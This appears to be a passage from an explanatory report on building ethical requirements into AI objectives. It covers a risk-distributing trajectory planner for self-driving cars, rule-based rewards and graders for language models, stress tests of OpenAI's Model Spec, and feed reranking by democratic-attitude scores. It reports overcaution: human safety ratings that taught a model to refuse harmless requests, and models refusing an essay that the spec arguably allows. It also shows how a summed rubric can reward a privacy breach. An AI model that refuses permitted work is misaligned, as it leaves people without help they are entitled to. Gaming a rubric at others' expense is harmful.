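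Agents that learn by acting are the hardest case. An agent's choices determine which situations it meets and therefore what it learns, whereas an X-ray classifier receives the same images whatever it reports. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent won far fewer games when a separate program imposed the rules only after training, because it kept planning routes that the rules would block. Autor and colleagues exclude such sequential settings, so their results don't justify removing the ethical penalty from an agent's training.

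## A worked case: a driving cost function built from ethics recommendations

A self-driving car distributes risk among people even when no crash is imminent. If it is driving between a truck and a cyclist, for example, moving away from the truck makes its passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger. In 2020 a European Commission expert group published 20 recommendations on the ethics of such vehicles, one of which calls for shared ethical principles in distributing these risks. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner designed to fit the recommendations.

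The planner decides where the car goes over the next couple of seconds. It generates many candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and estimates the risk that each path creates for everyone nearby. It sets aside the paths that break a limit, calculates a cost for the rest, and follows the one with the lowest cost. It repeats this process a moment later.

### From the recommendations to the terms

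*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a dissertation on the same planner, links the planner's cost terms to numbered recommendations. Other requirements came from other bodies.

| Requirement | Who set it | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute risk by shared ethical principles | EU expert group, recommendation 6 | Adds up terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off |
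| Redress inequalities in vulnerability | EU expert group, recommendation 5 | Estimates harm separately for people with and without a vehicle around them, and penalises unequal risks |
| Create a culture of responsibility | EU expert group, recommendation 8 | Gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger |
| Cause no "non-tolerable risk" | United Nations Economic Commission for Europe | Sets a maximum acceptable risk |
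| Put safety above other goals | Ethics committees | Ignores speed and comfort when no path is within the limits |

None of these requirements determines a formula. Geisslinger included only principles that agreed with the guidelines and that an engineer could write as mathematics. The expert group's recommendations also cover privacy and explainability, which a cost function for steering can't provide.

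### Measuring the risk to one person

The planner defines risk as an expected harm:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. Suppose a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck collide head-on, each at 10 metres per second. The planner's formula gives a speed change of about 18 metres per second for the car and about 2 for the truck, so the collision counts as far more harmful to the people in the car.

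Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert the change in speed into the probability of an injury that is serious or worse, and used that probability as the harm score. They left out age, gender and other personal characteristics, as ethics committees require. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but any cost function implies an answer. Theirs gives a likely death the same score as an equally likely serious injury.

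The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. It leaves out other sources of uncertainty, such as whether the car's sensors have located a cyclist correctly. The predictions may also be unreliable. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same network for a later planner and found that the network often made physically impossible predictions with too much confidence. They replaced those predictions with a simpler model. Such errors affect every ethical term, because the terms only redistribute the risks that the network helps to estimate.

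### The limit and the cost

The maximum acceptable risk works as a strict priority with a threshold. If any path is physically possible, free of collisions and within the risk limit, the planner considers only such paths and adds up the costs of risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car reaches its destination) for each. If no such path exists, it picks the lowest-risk path from the best category still available.

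The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

risk cost = total-risk weight × average risk + equality weight × average difference in risk + worst-off weight × (greatest harm)^power − responsibility discount

The average difference compares every pair of road users. The worst-off term is based on the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. Because this term leaves out probabilities, which are usually tiny, it would outweigh the others, so the planner shrinks it by raising the harm to a power. Someone has to choose that power, and it acts as one more weight, since a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.25 with a power of 2 and about 0.06 with a power of 4.

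Geisslinger combines the principles because each one can go badly wrong alone. For example, following only the equality principle would mean choosing certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats them equally.

### Three paths and three people

The combination can also go wrong. Suppose a car can take one of three paths past three people, and a collision would harm each of them equally on any path. The worst-off term is then the same for every path, so it can be left out of the comparison. The last three columns show the remaining cost for a total-risk weight of 1 and different equality weights.

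| Path | Risk to each person | Average risk | Inequality | Cost, equality weight 0.1 | Cost, equality weight 0.22 | Cost, equality weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.01, 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

B has 0.01 more average risk than A and 0.06 less inequality, so it beats A once the equality weight exceeds a sixth of the total-risk weight. Reasonable people could choose either path, because B halves the risk to the person in most danger but makes the other two five times as likely to be hurt.

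Path C is much harder to defend. It helps nobody and multiplies two people's risk by ten, yet at equal weights it ties with A. Path B would beat both, but a path like B may not exist on a real road.

The problem starts at a lower weight when the three risks are all different. With risks of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 and equal weights, the average (0.053) and the inequality (0.060) add up to a cost of 0.113. If only the safest person's risk changes, rising to 0.05, the average becomes 0.067 and the inequality 0.033, so the cost falls to 0.100. With any number of road users, extra risk to the safest person lowers the inequality term by twice as much as it raises the average. Raising that person's risk therefore lowers the planner's cost whenever the equality weight is more than half of the total-risk weight. An engineer could prevent this by first discarding any path that is worse for someone and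 better for nobody, in risk or in travel.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example in their simulation and left the real values to a future social consensus. For the dissertation, Geisslinger ran a nine-question online survey. In each question, respondents chose the better of two ways to distribute probabilities and harms between two people. The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. The equality weight is about 0.22 times the total-risk weight, which is large enough to favor B over A but too small to reward endangering the safest person.

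Some mix of the three principles could explain about 81% of participants' answers without contradiction, compared with about 7% for random answers. But most participants were men, most were German, and they disagreed widely about the worst-off. The survey also covered only how to divide risk between people. Geisslinger set the weight of risk against speed by experiment, so participants had no say in how much slower a car should travel to protect a cyclist.

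### The responsibility term

The last term reduces the weight given to risks faced by people responsible for the danger. The planner calculates the area each road user could physically reach while obeying traffic law. If a possible collision lies outside that area, it treats the road user as responsible and gives their risk less weight. It also gives slightly less weight to the risk of motor vehicle drivers, however they behave, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the term is fair and may discourage pedestrians from relying on a car to stop when they step out in front of it.

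One version of the preprint has a misprint in the cost formula. It subtracts the total-risk term from itself, which would remove total risk from the cost. The accompanying text describes a discount for responsibility instead, and the version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has the right symbol.

The corrected formula still has a scaling problem because it divides the total-risk term by the number of road users but not the responsibility term. Suppose there are three road users and one of them has a responsibility of 0.5. Before the common weight is applied, that person's risk counts for 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the two terms together reward the car for increasing that risk. The dissertation divides both terms by the number of road users, which gives (1 − 0.5)/3 = 1/6, half of what anyone else's risk counts for. Geisslinger explains that without this safeguard the car could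 try to endanger the responsible person, which would amount to punishment.

The planner has no agreed values for how much responsibility a given violation carries, though running a red light is presumably worse than forgetting to signal. It also can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The simulations couldn't test the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed routes and never reacted to the car.

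### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from several countries, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which had no risk term. Most risks were close to zero, so to see differences they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

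The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical and selfish planners produced similar risks for the car, but the ethical planner produced significantly lower risks for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers conclude that the ethical planner shifts risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and that it reduces their risk by more than it raises the car's.

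The results for harm in simulated accidents were weaker. Harm to other road users was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and to the small number of accidents.

The dissertation repeated the comparison with the survey's weights and added three planners that each followed a single principle. The table shows the total harm scores from all accidents. "Everyone else" includes pedestrians and cyclists.

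| Planner | Car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

This time, the ethical planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists compared with the selfish one. Some of that harm moved to the self-driving car, but more moved to people in other vehicles, whose harm rose from 3.16 to 4.23 (the figure for everyone else minus the figure for pedestrians and cyclists). This may well be the policy's aim, since these people have a vehicle to protect them, but they didn't choose to ride in the self-driving car.

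Most of the benefit seems to come from counting everyone's risk, and little from the fairness principles. The planner that minimised only total risk did slightly better than the ethical planner for the car, for everyone else and overall. The ethical planner did better only for pedestrians and cyclists, by 0.08. With so few accidents, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

On its own, the worst-off principle caused almost as much harm as having no risk term, and it protected pedestrians and cyclists less well than the selfish planner did. A term that ignores probability can make the car accept a likely milder collision to avoid an unlikely severe one. The survey nevertheless gave this principle about a third of the weight. Its participants judged how to treat people in a few clearly described cases and could not foresee what the formula would do in traffic.

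The maximum acceptable risk made more difference than the fairness terms. Geisslinger and colleagues proposed no value for it, and the dissertation tested several. Without a limit, total harm under the ethical planner was 15.21. A limit of 0.001 reduced it to 14.13, and 0.00001 reduced it to 12.00, but at 0.000001 it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down could cause accidents in this simulation because the vehicles behind never braked, so the best value in these tests may not be the best on a real road. Choosing the limit is also a political decision, because it determines how much danger the public should accept in return for mobility.

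The planner's code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, is public, so other people can check all this. It includes settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners and instructions for rerunning the scenarios.

### Objections and later designs

Philosophers soon criticised the planner. Geisslinger and colleagues published the journal version in February 2023, and *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) replied in the same journal. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection as follows: the planner takes some principles out of context, and the principles may directly oppose each other. The principles can conflict, but that objection is not decisive because the weights are meant to resolve such conflicts. The objection about context is more serious. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the worst-off term to the philosopher John Rawls,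 whose theory is about how a society's institutions should treat its least advantaged members. That theory gives little support to a rule for avoiding the most severe possible collision regardless of its probability.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, it can see the other vehicle clearly and so predicts little danger, but the other driver can't anticipate the manoeuvre. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That seems mistaken, since the planner's harm formula depends on the mass of each vehicle.

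The alternative cost function estimates two risks for each encounter, one to the car and one to the other road user. An egoistic version minimises the first, an altruistic version the second, and a collective version the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% in 683 simulated scenarios and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it put the car in much more danger for little further benefit to others.

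The collective version has no equality or worst-off term, which fits the dissertation's finding that total risk accounts for most of the effect. It also makes the car merge into a narrow gap when other drivers can easily predict its movements and wait for a wider one when they can't. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They also report their main results in the same risk units that the planner minimises, so the results don't show that fewer people would be hurt.

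Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, keep the earlier planner's approach to risk but replace its hand-written choice of path with reinforcement learning. Their agent learns to drive efficiently within a limit on ethical risk, which a Lagrangian multiplier enforces. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training program replays them more often than routine ones. Li and Okhrin report that their agent posed less ethical risk than the baselines they tested while maintaining driving performance.

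The limit on ethical risk applies to an average, so many safe drives can offset a few very dangerous ones. In training, the agent also predicted the movements of pedestrians and cyclists by taking their true future paths and adding some random error. No real car has access to those paths, so the agent's results for the people most at risk may be too optimistic.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) moves furthest from written policy. Its program takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, then chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. Its explicit ethical terms are off by default, so most of the reward comes from a model trained on the preferences of two people. They were recruited from a college population because they had never studied ethical theory.

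The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and labelled each with the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians. After training on the two raters' preferences, the agent chose that action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers instead trained it directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the agent learned ethics as people practise it.

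That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Swerving left was the correct action in half of the scenarios, yet the agent trained on preferences never swerved left, though it did swerve right. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction doesn't obviously explain why it avoided only one direction. The researchers' analysis also suggests that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, so some of the agent's apparent morality may just be a training failure.

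## Scoring behaviour against a written policy

A program can count killed cows or calculate a change in speed, but it has no simple way to count condescending answers or needless refusals. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write their requirements for such behaviour in prose. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. To train a model to follow such a document, a developer needs a grader, usually another language model, that reads each answer and scores how well it follows the policy. The ethical loss is the negative of that score.

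### From a clause to an update

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe every step of a method they developed at OpenAI. The method starts with a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which specifies the right response to each kind of request. Under the behaviour policy, the model should refuse some requests briefly, but decline a request for self-harm methods with an apology that acknowledges the user's distress. It should comply with a request to classify a hateful text, because classifying hatred doesn't produce more of it.

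Mu and colleagues break these policies into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. The clause "refusals should not be judgmental" becomes a question about whether the answer criticises the user's request or values. The grader answers yes or no, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the proposition's score. The researchers found that language models are more accurate on narrow questions like this than when rating an answer against a whole policy.

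Rules then group the propositions into classes. In a simplified version for requests that the model should refuse, an ideal answer refuses without judging, a less good answer refuses and judges, and an unacceptable answer complies. Suppose the grader gives a polite refusal a probability of 0.9 that it refuses, 0.2 that it is judgmental and 0.1 that it complies. The class scores are products:

- ideal = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648
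- less good = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162
- unacceptable = 0.1

Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. If the classes have weights of 2, 1 and −4, the polite refusal earns 1.42 + 0.18 − 0.44 = 1.16. A scolding refusal, with a 0.9 probability of being judgmental and the other scores unchanged, earns only 0.54. The program adds this figure to a score from a separate model that has learned from human ratings of helpfulness:

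total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × feature)

A feature is any of the grader's proposition or class scores. Training adjusts the model so that answers with a higher total score become more likely. If two refusals are equally helpful but one is politer, training makes the politer one more likely.

The researchers use a program to set these weights. They first have a model write sets of answers whose ranking they already know, such as one ideal refusal, two refusals with bad traits and one answer with the forbidden content. The program then finds weights that reproduce the ranking. The policy therefore determines the order of the answers but not the gaps between their scores, which depend on the fitting. Those gaps matter because a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh a breach, as a high enough return can do under any weighted penalty.

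On a measure that combines safety and usefulness, the model trained on written rules scored 97.1 out of 100, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. This gap overstates the benefit of the rules a little, because a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. The human ratings had lowered the score, largely by teaching the model to refuse harmless requests. Human raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. Some of OpenAI's raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. A developer can correct a written rule by editing it, whereas ratings often have to be collected again.

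### Where the text enters training

Developers have several ways to turn a policy into a signal, and they differ in how much the grader has to decide.

| Method | What people write | What the grader does | What changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution-based feedback | Broad principles | Picks the better of two answers | A reward model that has learned from the grader's choices |
| Rule-based rewards | Narrow propositions and a ranking of their combinations | Estimates whether each proposition is true | The weighted estimates, added to the helpfulness score |
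| Rubric rewards | A list of criteria with points | Marks each criterion | The total points |
| Reasoning over the policy | The policy's text or guidelines drawn from it | Scores the answer, and sometimes the reasoning before it | Rewards for applying the policy well |

Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example of the first method. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the grader to decide what harm is. They also argue that a reward model trained on examples can miss some of the policy, so they put the grader's scores directly into the reward. Their own method requires a detailed policy, though, and a list of narrow propositions may contain nothing relevant to a case that nobody foresaw, whereas a grader could still apply a broad principle.

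The fourth method suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason about the text of the policy. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a grader that scores both the reasoning and the final answer. Explicit scoring guidelines brought the grader's scores significantly closer to those of human annotators.

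### Leaving the policy in the prompt

A developer can also skip the training and put the policy in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. This doesn't change the model, and there is no loss function to measure how far an answer departs from the policy.

In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach because different uses of one model need different rules. A model trained to end every conversation that turns rude would be useless in customer service, where many people are angry. They define an ethical policy as a partial ordering of principles, such as "loyalty over impartiality". If the ordering doesn't settle a case, the model should reply that it can't resolve the case. Unlike a loss, a policy in a prompt can therefore leave two principles unranked, as Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering does.

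A model already favours some values before a prompt gives it a policy. In one example from Rao and colleagues, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, and her sick friend Aisha asks to be named as first author to help her get into a PhD programme. ChatGPT advised Monica to refuse. When told that Monica valued other people's well-being above professional duties, it replied that she might consider agreeing, but then argued for refusing anyway. That was a 2023 model, and Rao and colleagues already found GPT-4 much better at following a stated policy. But users can still manipulate prompts, and developers still need a grader to measure how often the model follows the policy.

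He, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *One Model for All*. They train a model once on several rewards and let each prompt state the weights, such as 0.7 for one reward and 0.3 for another. In a small test with an agent that can fish or gather wood, agents trained the ordinary way, with fixed weights, did almost entirely one or the other, much as no weight would select the moderate option B. The agent that took its weights from the prompt followed the requested mix. Letting the prompt set the weights is useful when the user is entitled to choose the balance, as with brevity against detail. It would be a poor way to enforce privacy, because the user may be asking for somebody else's records.

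### A rubric that rewards a breach

Suppose a public agency trains an assistant with a rubric that gives 4 points for accuracy, 3 for privacy, 2 for courtesy and 2 for completeness. One answer is accurate, polite and complete, but reveals another person's medical details. A second answer is accurate and reveals no private information, but is curt and incomplete.

| Criterion | Points | Answer that breaches privacy | Curt answer |
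|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Privacy | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Courtesy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Completeness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| **Sum with a pass/fail gate on privacy** | 11 | 0 | 7 |

Training on the sum of the scores makes a privacy breach more likely because courtesy and completeness together are worth more than privacy. This happens even though each criterion is reasonable and the grader has made no mistake. A gate gives any answer that fails on privacy a score of zero, however well it does on the other criteria, so the answer that protects privacy ranks higher.

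The agency could instead raise the points for privacy. Anything above 4 would make the curt answer score higher than the breach. But an answer that protects privacy and fails everything else would outscore the breach only if privacy were worth more than 8, over four times as much as courtesy. Weights that uneven may cause other problems. In *SAVeR²*, where the safety reward is a sum of several parts, training became unstable and ended with worse results when one weight was four times as large as the others.

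A gate has drawbacks too. If a model breaches privacy in every answer it tries, every answer scores zero, and training can't favour one over another. A grader's mistake also has a larger effect. If the grader wrongly fails a perfect answer on privacy, the answer loses 3 points under the sum and 11 under the gate.

Even so, the gate can work with a fairly unreliable grader. Suppose the grader misjudges privacy 10% of the time in either direction and marks everything else correctly. The breach then averages 1.1 points, because it gets the full 11 whenever the grader misses the problem, while the curt answer averages 6.3. The breach scores higher on average only if the grader is wrong more than 39% of the time, whereas under the plain sum it scores higher even with a perfect grader.

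### The grader's own reading

Written rules can include context and exceptions that are hard to program. For example, a sentence could exempt archers from the Craftax rule against distant attacks, and a capable grader could apply the exemption to other dangerous creatures that the sentence doesn't name. But the developer then depends on the grader's interpretation, which is much harder to inspect than a distance of five tiles.

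Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of grader. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of model on their propositions, and average accuracy was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, from smallest to largest. The smallest did worse than random guessing would on yes-or-no questions. The 94% is probably too high, because the researchers measured it on the same 518 hand-labelled answers that they had used to improve the grader's instructions. Even a grader that is right 94% of the time would judge ten propositions in a row correctly only about half the time, if its errors were independent.

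Those accuracy figures depend on each question having a right answer. With a long policy, competent graders can disagree about what the text requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked each to judge the same 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%.

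Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the answers. Two graders that flagged answers at random, at the same rates as Claude and o3, would agree on about half. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three graders together reached 0.42. If every answer has one correct verdict, one of the two graders is wrong whenever Claude and o3 differ, so either Claude or o3 was wrong on at least 16% of the answers.

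The disagreements were mostly about interpretation. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one. o3 rated the answer compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Another answer explained how banks assess loans, using an invented example. Claude accepted it, but o3 faulted it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. Two models trained on the same written policy would therefore learn different versions of it if Claude graded one and o3 graded the other.

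### Stress-testing the text

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to find faults in the policy itself. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflicted. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that a move to cloud computing would definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. The team also wrote versions in which the user already favoured one of the two values. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

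Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed every answer on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. These counts don't show how often models disagree in ordinary conversations, because every scenario was built to force a conflict between two values.

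The team used OpenAI's Model Spec to test whether divergence points to faults in a policy's text, because it was the only detailed public policy of its kind at the time. The three graders voted on five OpenAI models' answers to 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups. "Fail" includes answers the graders found ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
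|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last row. If five quite different answers all break the policy, perhaps no answer could satisfy it. Scenarios where all five answers broke the policy were 4.6 times as common when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in random scenarios. Within the group where those models disagreed, such cases made up 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

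Most of the 4.6-fold rise, however, occurs because failures of every sort are more common in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagree strongly. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of those with high disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find scenarios worth reading, but it distinguishes a faulty policy from a hard question much less well than the 4.6-fold rise suggests.

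The examples are more persuasive than the rates. In some scenarios, information could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Providing it broke the safety rules, but withholding it broke the instruction to "assume best intentions". In another scenario, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The graders found that both failed to take an objective point of view, though it is hard to see what an objective answer would have been.

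Answers that passed sometimes differed in how helpful they were. A user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, and all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The graders found them all compliant. If that verdict were the reward, training would not favour the more helpful refusals.

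Disagreement between models can't reveal a fault they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this conflicts with the Model Spec, which allows arguments from any part of the spectrum of opinion and includes an example where the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. The refusal could equally follow from the requirement to be accurate, since public controversy doesn't change the medical evidence. The developer would have to state in the policy which clause takes priority. Until then, the response depends on something else in each model's training. Where the policy was ambiguous, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency.

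### Scoring posts for their effect on democracy

Written criteria can also control systems that don't generate text, such as social media feeds. Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, because clicks and likes are easy to record. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) wanted to rank posts by their likely effect on democratic attitudes, which clicks and likes don't measure. Political scientists had already defined eight anti-democratic attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. Jia and colleagues turned these definitions into scoring instructions, and call an objective built this way a "societal objective function".

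Two researchers scored 405 political posts from Facebook, giving each post 1 to 3 points on each of eight attitudes, for a total between 8 and 24. GPT-4 then scored the posts from the same instructions. On 200 posts set aside for testing, GPT-4's totals correlated at 0.75 with the researchers' totals and differed from them by 1.2 points on average.

GPT-4's total scores were good, but it scored support for undemocratic practices poorly. The researchers gave 99% of the test posts the lowest score for this attitude, so always choosing that score would have been right 99% of the time. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time. The instructions may partly explain the errors. A post gets 3 points if it supports an undemocratic practice, insults the other party and is emotional or exaggerated. It gets 2 if it only insults or exaggerates. A calm post urging a party to ignore an election result therefore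 fits none of the scores, while an angry post that supports nothing undemocratic gets 2. These errors barely affected the ranking because the attitude was so rare, but they would make GPT-4 with these instructions unsuitable for a platform concerned mainly with election denial.

The team then tested whether lower scores meant less hostility. In the first experiment, 1,380 American partisans read 60 posts in one of six feeds or saw no feed. People whose feed put high-scoring posts at the bottom were 5.0 points less hostile to the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people whose feed ranked posts by engagement. The difference was 5.5 points in a second experiment, which had 558 people and used GPT-4's scores instead of the researchers'.

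A plain chronological feed did just as well, with hostility 4.8 points lower than under the engagement feed. The first experiment is therefore better evidence against ranking by engagement than for ranking by this score. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a later experiment on people's real feeds. A 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, gives the details. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered posts on X, so they didn't need the company's permission. A language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed, and the researchers treated posts with at least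 four as harmful.

The 1,256 participants used X for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. After three days without changes, the extension pushed harmful posts down the feed for one group and added more for another. Each had its own control group, which kept the original feed. The rule for the first group was in effect a strict priority with a threshold.

| Measure, compared with the control group | Fewer harmful posts | More harmful posts |
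|---|---|---|
| Exposure to harmful posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while browsing (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while browsing (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and both come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth with three years or more of the usual growth in American polarisation. But they measured warmth the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may not last, and the effects on anger and sadness had already faded by then. All the participants were partisans who saw a fair amount of politics on X. The experiment used X's own ranking as the comparison, so a chronological feed might have done as well.

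Still, this is stronger evidence than a grader's agreement with human raters, which shows only that both read the criteria similarly. Here, changing how much high-scoring content people saw changed how they felt about their opponents, which is what the criteria were supposed to capture.

The effect on engagement is less certain. None of the engagement measures changed significantly, but the researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect changes in feelings. The group with fewer harmful posts reshared 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but a company would notice a real drop of that size.

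The extension didn't delete anything because the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship, according to Jia, who also worked on this experiment and spoke to Northeastern University. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. That helped the experiment, because people who don't know what has changed can't adjust their answers to suit the researchers. If changes on a live platform were as hard to notice, someone whose post the grader had scored wrongly would probably never find out.

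## What a single number can and cannot represent

A penalty, a budget and a grader's score all reduce an option to one number. Critics often object that ethics can't fit into one number, but they mean different things by this. Some ethical requirements can't be represented by any single number. Others can be, but not by a number that a system averages over possible outcomes, or not by a reward that depends only on the current moment.

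### The case for a single number

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences meet four conditions act as if they were maximising the average of a single quantity, called utility. The preferences are between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain results. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the conditions:

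- Completeness: for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

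The continuity axiom lets us assign numerical utilities to ranked outcomes. Suppose a patient ranks recovery above chronic pain and chronic pain above death. We can set the utility of recovery at 1 and that of death at 0. If the patient is indifferent between certain chronic pain and an operation with an 80% chance of recovery and a 20% chance of death, then chronic pain has a utility of 0.8. Another operation has a 50% chance of recovery, a 40% chance of chronic pain and a 10% chance of death. Its average utility is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82, so the patient should prefer it to certain chronic pain.

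Anyone who chooses consistently between risks of pain and death has already fixed an exchange rate between them, so this argument doesn't have to assume that they share a natural unit. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every utility or adding 3 to each leaves the choices unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it stands for.

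In 1955, John Harsanyi extended the argument to groups. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises his result. Suppose that each person and society as a whole have utility functions, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person's average utility is the same under both. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, which is the kind of formula that uses welfare weights.

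### Turning duties into outcomes

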